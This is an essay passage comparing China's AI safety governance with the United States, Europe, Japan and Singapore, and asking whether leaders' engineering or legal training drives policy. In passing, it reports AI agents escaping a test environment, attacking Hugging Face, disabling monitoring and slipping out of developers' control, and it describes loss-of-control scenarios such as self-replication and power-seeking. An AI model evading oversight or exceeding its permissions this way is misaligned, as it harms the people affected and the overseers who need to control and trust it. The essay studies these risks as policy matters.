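TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, turned some of these concerns into an official document. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) presents itself as a way to implement Xi's 2023 initiative. The committee has revised it since. This is how the passages on loss of control have changed:

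| Version | Loss of control |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Intelligence might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" before AI does these things; preventing loss of control becomes a governance principle |
| 3.0, 2026 | AI may show a "self-accelerating trend" |

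The first two rows are based on *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The third is based on Thorbecke's Bloomberg column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

In 2024 TC260 listed loss of control last among ethical problems, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. A year later the committee made preventing it one of five principles for the whole framework. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Zhou's laboratory, called this a "major leap" in a commentary on the CAC's website. China Daily reports that Wang thought the main aim had changed from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. He also wrote that the framework protects the long-term survival of humanity, alongside national security and social stability.

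The 2024 scenario appears to draw on the scientists' work. It includes AI copying itself and seeking power, which are both among the Beijing red lines that scientists had published six months earlier. Self-awareness is not among them, but Gao's 2021 paper contains a similar fear about machine consciousness. A regulator interested only in censorship would have had little reason to write about any of this. Still, the drafters could have taken the same ideas from foreign companies' reports or from science fiction, and no one has published an account of who proposed the passage.

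The framework is not binding, so a company that ignores it breaks no law and cannot be fined under it. It can still matter because TC260 also writes the standards that companies have to meet in practice before they launch a chatbot, and ideas can move from the framework into those standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that the CAC uses the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI policy. That gives the agency a bureaucratic reason to add new dangers each year, regardless of what scientists tell it.

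Officials have started to apply the idea of loss of control to AI agents. In the May 2026 joint policy on agents, the CAC and two other agencies listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk, according to The Straits Times. They want developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper actions, and users to keep the final say over its decisions. This kind of loss of control, which would include an agent deleting the wrong folder, is much more ordinary than machines competing with humanity for power.

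### CnAISDA

After Britain and the United States set up government AI safety institutes in late 2023, other countries followed and formed an international network without China. Chinese experts who wanted to take part had no obvious body to represent them. Several institutions could have claimed the role, including Zhou's laboratory in Shanghai and Zeng's institute in Beijing.

In February 2025, just before a summit on AI in Paris, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets it as an attempt to join international discussions on AI safety. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Elmgren and Guest credit Chinese AI experts with creating the association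 and call its creation a pivotal moment for China's governance of advanced AI.

The association's Chinese name, literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", describes it better than the English one, because it is a network and development comes first. Members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the industry ministry's think tank CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Xue's institute at Tsinghua organised its official side event at the Paris summit, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

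CnAISDA can speak for Chinese experts abroad, bring them together at home and draw on its members' research. One member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, trains large models and runs OpenCompass, which tests models on hundreds of benchmarks. In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks. The laboratory used it to test recent models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, self-replication and deception, and found that none crossed the framework's red lines.

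But CnAISDA cannot require a company to hand over a model or delay a launch, and its strongest member, the Shanghai laboratory, doesn't seem to have that power either. Triolo, a technology analyst, found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to other developers' models before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve them. The laboratory also competes with the companies whose models it might judge. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later article, likewise describes CnAISDA as a body of leading experts that faces obstacles in turning ambition into influence.

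In 2025 Geopolitechs predicted that a new world AI organisation China was proposing would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. This hasn't happened so far. The World AI Cooperation Organization now exists, but it mostly offers training and infrastructure to developing countries. At the 2026 conference, CnAISDA was still taking part in workshops and international dialogues alongside the standards bodies and company researchers. Triolo thinks "Where is China's AI safety institute?" was the wrong question for foreigners to keep asking, because Beijing often spreads this kind of work across overlapping institutions. He is probably right about the design, but it has an obvious gap because no institution in the network can stop a model, although all of them can test one.

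### Ding Xuexiang's brakes

Ding Xuexiang, a former materials researcher, heads the party's science and technology commission. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he compared AI to driving on a motorway and said that without control of the brakes, "we can't confidently press the accelerator" (China Daily, 2025). He also warned that disorderly international competition could turn AI into a "grey rhino", a danger that people see coming but ignore.

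Ding used the brake metaphor in answer to a question from the forum's founder, and went on to call for responsible governance. It is a good metaphor, and an engineer could easily have thought of it, but in the transcript published by Geopolitechs (2025) he begins by praising openness and scientific exchange, which is standard Chinese diplomacy. He also describes brakes as a way to let the driver go faster, without implying that the car should sometimes stop.

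At home he has often stressed speed and independence. His keynote at a digital technology summit in April 2026 was about self-reliance and open cooperation in AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026). The commission he heads is responsible for research strategy, so it could pay for much more work on AI safety. Its budgets would be better evidence of his views than his speeches, but it publishes very little.

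Other leaders without his experience say much the same. The Star's *Li* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned of "increasingly prominent risks of losing control of technology" and of serious consequences if governance falls behind. Li studied agricultural mechanisation but made his career as an official. Xi, who never worked as an engineer, has gone further than either of them. A long technical career is therefore unlikely to be why Chinese leaders talk about losing control of AI.

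### Xi at the 2026 World AI Conference

Xi gave the keynote at the conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, the first time he had attended in person. According to the official text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026), he said governments should take both "inherent and secondary risks" of AI seriously. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and, near the end, measures "to forestall loss of control".

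Arcesati thinks this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control over AI specifically. He had raised loss of control in January at a study session on future technologies in general. His distinction between inherent and secondary risks might mean that he worries about flaws inside the models as well as their misuse, though she is careful not to read too much into it. A day earlier, the party's main theory journal had carried an essay that treated human control more broadly, as a matter of preserving people's judgement and power.

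Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, was in the audience. He reportedly told someone nearby that he could have written the safety part of Xi's speech himself. But safety was one of four main points, and the first was openness and growth. In the same paragraph as human control, Xi also criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security too far, presumably meaning American export controls.

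Xi also promoted open-source AI, which is hard to keep under control. When a developer releases an open-weight model, anybody can download it, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The developer cannot recall it if it turns out to be dangerous. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, took the speech to mean that China wasn't ready to give up open source despite these concerns. She expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what developers could publish.

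Two people who attended gave different impressions in the same collection. Triolo called Xi's comments on safety groundbreaking and thought that attention to severe risks was growing. Graylin, a former technology executive, heard from contacts close to the regulators that "safety" in practice still meant security and control of information. He concluded that proposals about runaway AI were unlikely to make much progress with Beijing, and that cooperation against hackers or chemical and biological weapons had better prospects. They could both be right, since Triolo was mainly watching the safety institutes and Graylin was mainly watching the regulators and companies.

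The party's language has become stronger since then. In November 2026 its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could give AI goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who traced the origins of the AI rules, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet (quoted in jacquesthibs 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong). The article did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

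### The engineers who want to go faster

Most technical people in Chinese AI work on building it. Graylin found that the leading developers generally treat safety as compliance with the rules rather than as a research priority of their own, and that their plans largely leave out loss of control. They already find the rules burdensome.

Concordia AI looked at 13 leading Chinese developers and found that only three had published the results of risk evaluations. That is a low number, considering that 17 Chinese companies had signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, including promises to test their models and be more transparent. The other ten developers may have tested their models privately, so the finding is more about openness than effort. Outsiders can't tell whether those ten found something worrying or didn't test at all.

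Some developers openly pursue what Zheng warned about. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improving AI "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. His impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take human-level AI seriously but not superintelligence. If so, their engineers may accept the scientists' reasoning about a machine that can outwit everybody but not expect to build one soon.

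Several developers also told Graylin that a lab short of chips is more likely to skimp on testing, and that the United States would relax its chip restrictions if it really cared about safety. This argument has some merit, because thorough testing takes a lot of computing power. But the developers also want the chips for training bigger models, and they did not say how much of any new supply would go to safety.

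The ministries have targets for growth. In August 2025 the State Council adopted the "AI Plus" plan, which aims for 70 percent of the relevant market to use AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The planning commission led the work under its head at the time, Zheng Shanjie, a technocrat in the strict sense. Local leaders have little reason to be more cautious than he was. Graylin reports that superiors judge them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation and social stability, and a dangerous model would improve their record on at least two of these measures if it had not yet hurt anyone.

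Beijing can also be hostile to foreign warnings. According to Thorbecke, it dismissed some of the alarms of autumn 2026 as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) says Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. This makes it harder for scientists such as Yao and Zhang to persuade the leadership, because their case depends partly on agreeing with foreigners.

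Some of the persuasion may be coming from events instead. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found that Kimi K3, a model by the Beijing company Moonshot, had got around the barriers of its testing environment. By December Thorbecke (2026) had written in another column, *The AI arms race has a new front*, that Chinese companies were finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue.

Engineers and computer scientists are on both sides of the debate. Those who warn about loss of control mostly work in universities and state-backed institutes, while those who want faster development mostly work in companies or in ministries that promote industry. Zhou, who has to build models and test them, wants both faster development and protection against loss of control.

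### Did the scientists change policy?

Leaders may have already decided to talk about AI safety and called on scientists who would support them. Xi asked for controllable AI in 2018, when hardly any Chinese scientists were publicly discussing extreme risks. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to both the development of human-level AI and its risks, six months before the first of the international dialogues that Yao and Zhang convene. Xi also picks the subjects of study sessions, so a scientist is invited to lecture at one because Xi is already interested in the subject.

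Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group gives another reason for the change, one that doesn't depend on scientists. She wrote for DigiChina that Chinese decision-makers gave little attention to the safety of the models themselves while Chinese models lagged behind American ones. As the Chinese models caught up, she argues, Beijing had more reason to show foreign audiences that it shared their concerns. She leaves open whether Beijing will act on those concerns.

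Some leaders are also afraid of other countries' AI. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure, and called for stronger AI *anquan*. Ministers can recognize the danger of a rival's hacking tools without advice from computer scientists.

The scientists' influence is easiest to see in the specific risks that official documents name. A leader's call for "controllable" AI could mean almost anything, but self-replication, sudden leaps in intelligence and AI that speeds up its own development all appeared in Chinese scientists' papers and joint statements before they appeared in official documents. Scientists also supplied the specifics in 1980, when party leaders already wanted fewer births and Song Jian's group provided the numbers.

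Scientists have asked for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and for a ban on systems that improve themselves without human approval, but neither is a rule in China. Zhipu can announce a self-training model without apparent fear of punishment. No leader has taken up Zhou Zhihua's suggestion that researchers leave strong AI alone. The government has mostly accepted requests that were easy to grant, such as a new principle in a voluntary framework or a sentence in a speech.

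This suggests that scientists have helped decide how Chinese leaders describe the danger, but have had much less say over what companies may build. They might have had more influence in private, through reports that nobody outside the government has read. The best public evidence of greater influence would be a decision that hurts somebody powerful, such as regulators giving the Shanghai laboratory the right to inspect a rival's model and then keeping a national champion's product off the market because of what it found.

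## Comparison with the United States and other countries

If leaders' training drives policy on dangerous technology, countries whose leaders studied different subjects should have different policies. A country's policy should also change when leaders with different training replace the old ones. Researchers can check both predictions without seeing secret reports.

China and Germany both had heads of government trained in science when the Fukushima accident happened, but they made different long-term decisions about nuclear power. Angela Merkel, then chancellor of Germany, had a doctorate in quantum chemistry and had worked for about 12 years as a research scientist. She was at least as much a technocrat as Wen Jiabao, the geologist who led China's government. Within days of the accident, China stopped approving new reactors and Germany shut its oldest ones. China resumed building after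 19 months, while Germany decided that summer to give up nuclear power and closed its last reactors in 2023. Merkel faced a large anti-nuclear movement and, unlike Wen, had to compete in elections. Two weeks after the accident, her party lost a state it had governed for 58 years to a coalition led by the Greens.

### A third lawyers, a third technocrats

When the current US Congress began in January 2025, 187 of its 541 members (about 35 percent) held law degrees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025). They were 140 members of the House of Representatives (31.7 percent of the House) and 47 of the 100 senators, and nearly all of them had practised law. Only ten members of Congress were engineers. In China, Cheng Li found 13 people who had worked in law among the 376 members of the 2012 Central Committee.

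About a third of the Central Committee's full members in 2022 were technocrats, almost the same as the share of members of Congress who have law degrees. By head count, it is therefore about as accurate to call China an engineering state as to call Congress a body of lawyers.

Lawyers held nearly 80 percent of the seats in Congress in the mid-1800s and a little under 60 percent in the 1960s, far more than they do today. By Wang's account, building in the United States became harder as their share fell, which is the opposite of what would be expected if lawyers in office caused the obstruction. The lawyers he blames were suing the government from outside, so figures on the degrees of members of Congress don't include them.

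### Who regulated AI first

| Rules | Adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|
| China, recommendation algorithms | December 2021 | March 2022 |
| China, generative AI | July 2023 | August 2023 |
| European Union, AI Act | 2024 | In stages, from February 2025 to August 2028 |
| California, frontier AI law (SB 53) | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 |
| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
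| United States, general federal AI law | None | – |

China restricted AI early, while the US Congress, which has 187 law graduates, has still not passed a general AI statute. We would expect the opposite if engineers build things and lawyers block them.

Much of the difference comes from who writes the rules. The CAC can issue a regulation without asking the legislature, and its chatbot rules went from draft to enforcement in about four months. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and after amendments in 2026 the act will take full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The amendments postponed duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. But China's legislature hasn't been fast either and still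 has no official draft of an AI law.

The EU doesn't fit the theory well. Thierry Breton, the commissioner who led on the AI Act, is an engineer who had run a large computing company, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, is a physician. They proposed one of the most detailed and legalistic AI laws in the world.

Whether China was first also depends on what counts as an AI rule. In 2019 California began requiring some bots to disclose that they weren't human, and Texas made it a crime to publish certain deepfakes just before an election. These laws were narrow, but they took effect more than two years before China's rules on algorithms.

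The order changes again if we count only rules about technology risk. China's binding AI rules are mostly about content, and its plans for preventing loss of control are largely in a voluntary framework. Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The Illinois law covers models that contribute to mass casualties or major property damage by helping to make weapons, carrying out attacks or escaping their developer's control (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026). It applies to developers with very large models and more than $500 million in annual revenue (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

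So the lawyerly societies were arguably first to regulate the most serious dangers, but they didn't block much. All three state laws mainly require large developers to publish how they will manage these risks and to report serious incidents. Only Illinois also requires annual outside audits, which begin a year after its law takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is adequate, so a developer that promised very little could pass easily.

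### Technical people on both sides in America

Two American legislators with technical training have taken different positions on state AI laws. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's act in the state assembly, has a master's degree in computer science and previously worked for the software company Palantir. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has a master's degree in AI and founded a video game company. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Party and office probably explain the difference between Bores and Obernolte better than training does. A state legislator has an interest in state laws, and Obernolte's party has mostly opposed them.

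Speeches by national leaders don't fit the stereotype of bold engineers and cautious lawyers. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, a former materials researcher, said at Davos that AI needs brakes. Three weeks later Vice President JD Vance, a graduate of Yale Law School, told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. Both men were representing their governments, so neither speech is good evidence of how an engineer or a lawyer thinks.

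### Two lawsuits in San Francisco

One big difference under American law is that people outside the federal government can sue an AI developer over its safety practices. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a California judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits base their case on cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity.

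The nonprofits are using California's Unfair Competition Law. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that a defendant's conduct cost them money or property, so the groups say that the threats from AI forced them to divert resources from other work. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time resisting an insurer's policy. But the nonprofits want to halt an industry, which is much more than the association sought when it tried to end a single business practice.

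Four days later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 of OpenAI's agents had attacked the platform for roughly two and a half days in July, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta alleges unfair competition and a public nuisance, which in law means interference with rights a whole community shares. He doesn't have to show that the state lost money. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

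The fines might be tiny for a company of OpenAI's size. Bonta wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation. According to his complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000. The court could count far more violations, such as one for each customer OpenAI misled, but an order to change how the company tests models would probably matter more than the money.

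The suit has already made some information public. According to the complaint, OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of those incidents. In China, most leading developers do not publish any risk evaluations they conduct, and outsiders have no comparable way to learn about incidents. But lawsuits can also discourage openness. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosures that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise, which might well lead company lawyers to advise publishing less.

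Bonta doesn't answer to the president, which helps explain why states can act when the federal government won't. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI, mostly over harm to children and dangerous advice from ChatGPT. Florida's attorney general, a Republican, announced the earliest of these suits in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, and also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all these cases began after somebody was hurt or hacked. The nonprofits' suit is more likely to fail, but it is a better test of whether a court would stop a development in advance.

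### What lawyers and courts can do in China

China has more than 700,000 lawyers, roughly one for every 2,000 people, compared with one for every 260 in the United States. Most handle ordinary work such as contracts, divorces and patents. Chinese courts do sometimes rule against AI companies. In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered one to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) because its service had generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero to which it did not hold the rights.

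Suing the state is much harder in China. Since 1990 the law has let people challenge particular decisions by government agencies, such as fines, but not regulations or ministry rules. A developer might be able to contest a penalty from the CAC, but it cannot ask a court to strike down the chatbot rules. The law doesn't cover decisions by party bodies, and the party supervises the judges.

A Chinese nonprofit could not easily bring a suit like the one in San Francisco, because Chinese law mostly reserves lawsuits on behalf of the public for prosecutors and approved organisations. In privacy cases, the CAC helps decide which organisations may sue the companies it regulates.

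Officials have also kept lawyers away from cases that could embarrass the government. In July 2011 two high-speed trains collided near the city of Wenzhou, killing 40 people. The local lawyers' association told its members not to take victims' cases without reporting them first, because the cases could affect social stability. The association apologised after a public outcry. In 2008 contaminated milk powder had made about 300,000 infants ill. Courts turned away most of the parents who tried to sue the dairy companies, and the government arranged a compensation scheme instead. In July 2015 police detained or questioned around 300 human rights lawyers and activists.

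Companies are vulnerable too. In 2021 the Chinese government abruptly destroyed most of the country's $150 billion private tutoring industry. The Diplomat's *Why Viral Western Takes Still Misunderstand China's Political Economy* uses this to argue that China governs by political campaign rather than by engineering. American tutoring companies would have challenged such a move in court within days, regardless of their president's educational background.

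### Japan's law graduates

Curtis Milhaupt and Angela Zhang, law professors at Stanford and the University of Southern California, reject Wang's contrast for a different reason. In *Lawless State Capitalism Is No Answer to China's Rise* (2025), they argue that law restrains American capitalism but is also part of how it works. Investors commit money because they can predict what the government will do and hold it to account.

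Milhaupt and Zhang take their examples from the summer of 2025, when the Trump administration acquired a 10 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" with special powers in US Steel. It also agreed to relax export restrictions on some Nvidia and AMD chips in return for a share of the revenue, although a 2018 law bars the government from charging for export licences. Congress approved none of these deals, and nobody had challenged them in court when Milhaupt and Zhang wrote. They think intimidation kept companies quiet. If so, the right to sue is a weaker check on the government than it looks, because it only works when somebody is willing to sue. The chip deals also matter for technology risk, because a government that relied heavily on export restrictions for security would be unlikely to sell exceptions to them.

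Milhaupt and Zhang compare today's worries about China with those about Japan in the 1980s, when commentators feared that Americans were suing each other while Japan's best minds solved problems. Over the following decades, the American economy grew much faster than Japan's. This is a useful warning against panic, but it doesn't show that law was the reason America grew faster, since Japan also had a property crash and an ageing population.

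Japan's experience weakens Wang's argument that government by lawyers slows building. Japan built bullet trains and nuclear plants quickly during its postwar boom, when many of the officials running its economic ministries had law degrees from the University of Tokyo. But it had few lawyers in private practice, because for decades only about 500 people a year passed the bar exam. If law slows building, it is probably because outsiders can sue, not because officials studied law.

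### Singapore

Singapore has had many leaders with technical training. Lee Hsien Loong, prime minister from 2004 to 2024, studied mathematics and computer science, and Gan Kim Yong, a deputy prime minister, trained as an electrical engineer. Lee's successor, Lawrence Wong, is an economist.

Singapore's government has mostly tried to guide AI companies rather than compel them. It published a voluntary governance framework in 2019 and a testing toolkit called AI Verify in 2022, then added frameworks for generative AI and for agents. In early 2026 it still had no general AI law. It has been stricter about politics, and in 2024 it banned digitally faked videos of election candidates.

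Singapore's size probably explains its choice of a testing toolkit over a statute better than its leaders' engineering training does. A country of six million people that wants foreign technology companies to invest can't easily dictate terms to them. An engineer might well prefer a toolkit, which fits one version of the theory that leaders' training shapes policy, but Chinese leaders with similar training have approved binding rules and something close to a licence for chatbots.

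Singapore is also a good counterexample to Wang. Its founding prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, practised law before taking office in 1959. His government built housing for most of the population, and in the 1970s it told couples to "stop at two" children. Parents with more than two paid higher hospital fees and got lower priority for school places. These measures were far milder than China's one-child policy, but they show that a lawyer can also treat births as a number to reduce.

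India went further under Indira Gandhi, who was not an engineer. Officials had sterilisation quotas to meet, and doctors sterilised more than six million men in a single year in the mid-1970s, after she had suspended many civil liberties. When she finally held an election in 1977, she lost badly and the campaign ended, whereas China's leaders never had to face voters over the one-child policy.

### When the leaders change

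China's own history allows a test over time. Technocrats were scarce in the Politburo between 2012 and 2022, yet many of the country's first national laws on technology risk date from that decade:

| Year | Measure |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Cybersecurity Law |
| 2017 | Nuclear Safety Law |
| 2020 | Biosecurity Law, and a criminal ban on implanting gene-edited embryos |
| 2021 | Data Security Law, Personal Information Protection Law and the rules on recommendation algorithms |

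China evidently didn't need a Politburo full of engineers to regulate technology, but the engineers who dominated the party around 2000 regulated it too, with rules on genetically modified crops in 2001 and a Work Safety Law in 2002. Someone who thinks engineers resist regulation could still point to the rules made when the Politburo had fewer of them, and to the AI law, which lost its place in the government's plans after the technocrats returned in 2022. However, that didn't happen until 2025, and the same leadership passed the Atomic Energy Law that year.

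Lawyers are an equally plausible explanation for these laws. The number of Central Committee members with law degrees had risen sharply by 2012, just before the laws began to appear. However, few of those members had ever worked in law, and most of the laws dealt with problems that had only recently become urgent, such as news app algorithms, which no leadership could have regulated in 1999. Xi also took power in 2012 and made written law a bigger part of how the party governs. Because so many things changed at once in a single country, the dates can rule out the crudest versions of the theory but can't establish what caused the laws.

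### Other explanations

One-party rule explains the speed of China's technology policy better than the influence of engineers does. It lets an agency write binding rules in a few months and lets leaders close an industry without a vote or a trial. It doesn't fully explain China's approach, since Singapore has had the same ruling party since 1959 and has regulated AI companies much more lightly.

Industry lobbying has weakened rules under both American and Chinese elites. New York's legislature passed an audit requirement like the one in Illinois, but negotiators dropped it during months of talks in which the industry had a lot of influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Technology groups also fought the Illinois audits, though Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed that bill. Illinois governor JB Pritzker blames the lack of a federal law on politicians who are "captive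 to special interests", but he was promoting his own state's law at the time. Chinese companies helped to soften the CAC's chatbot rules. They can't sue the agency or fund its opponents, so they depend more on persuading officials than American companies do.

Neither the United States nor China has a general national AI law, and rivalry between them may be the best explanation. Swenson reports that President Trump wants American companies to stay ahead of China and has mostly encouraged them to police themselves. He also warned states not to regulate AI, although several ignored him (Levy, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). Some officials in Beijing see foreign calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Policymakers who fear losing a race could easily reach the same conclusion whether they trained as lawyers or engineers.

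Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and have stressed the need to regulate AI. The share of members with law degrees is unlikely to change much when the new Congress begins in January, so if Democrats pass a federal AI law, the change of party will explain it much better than legal training would.
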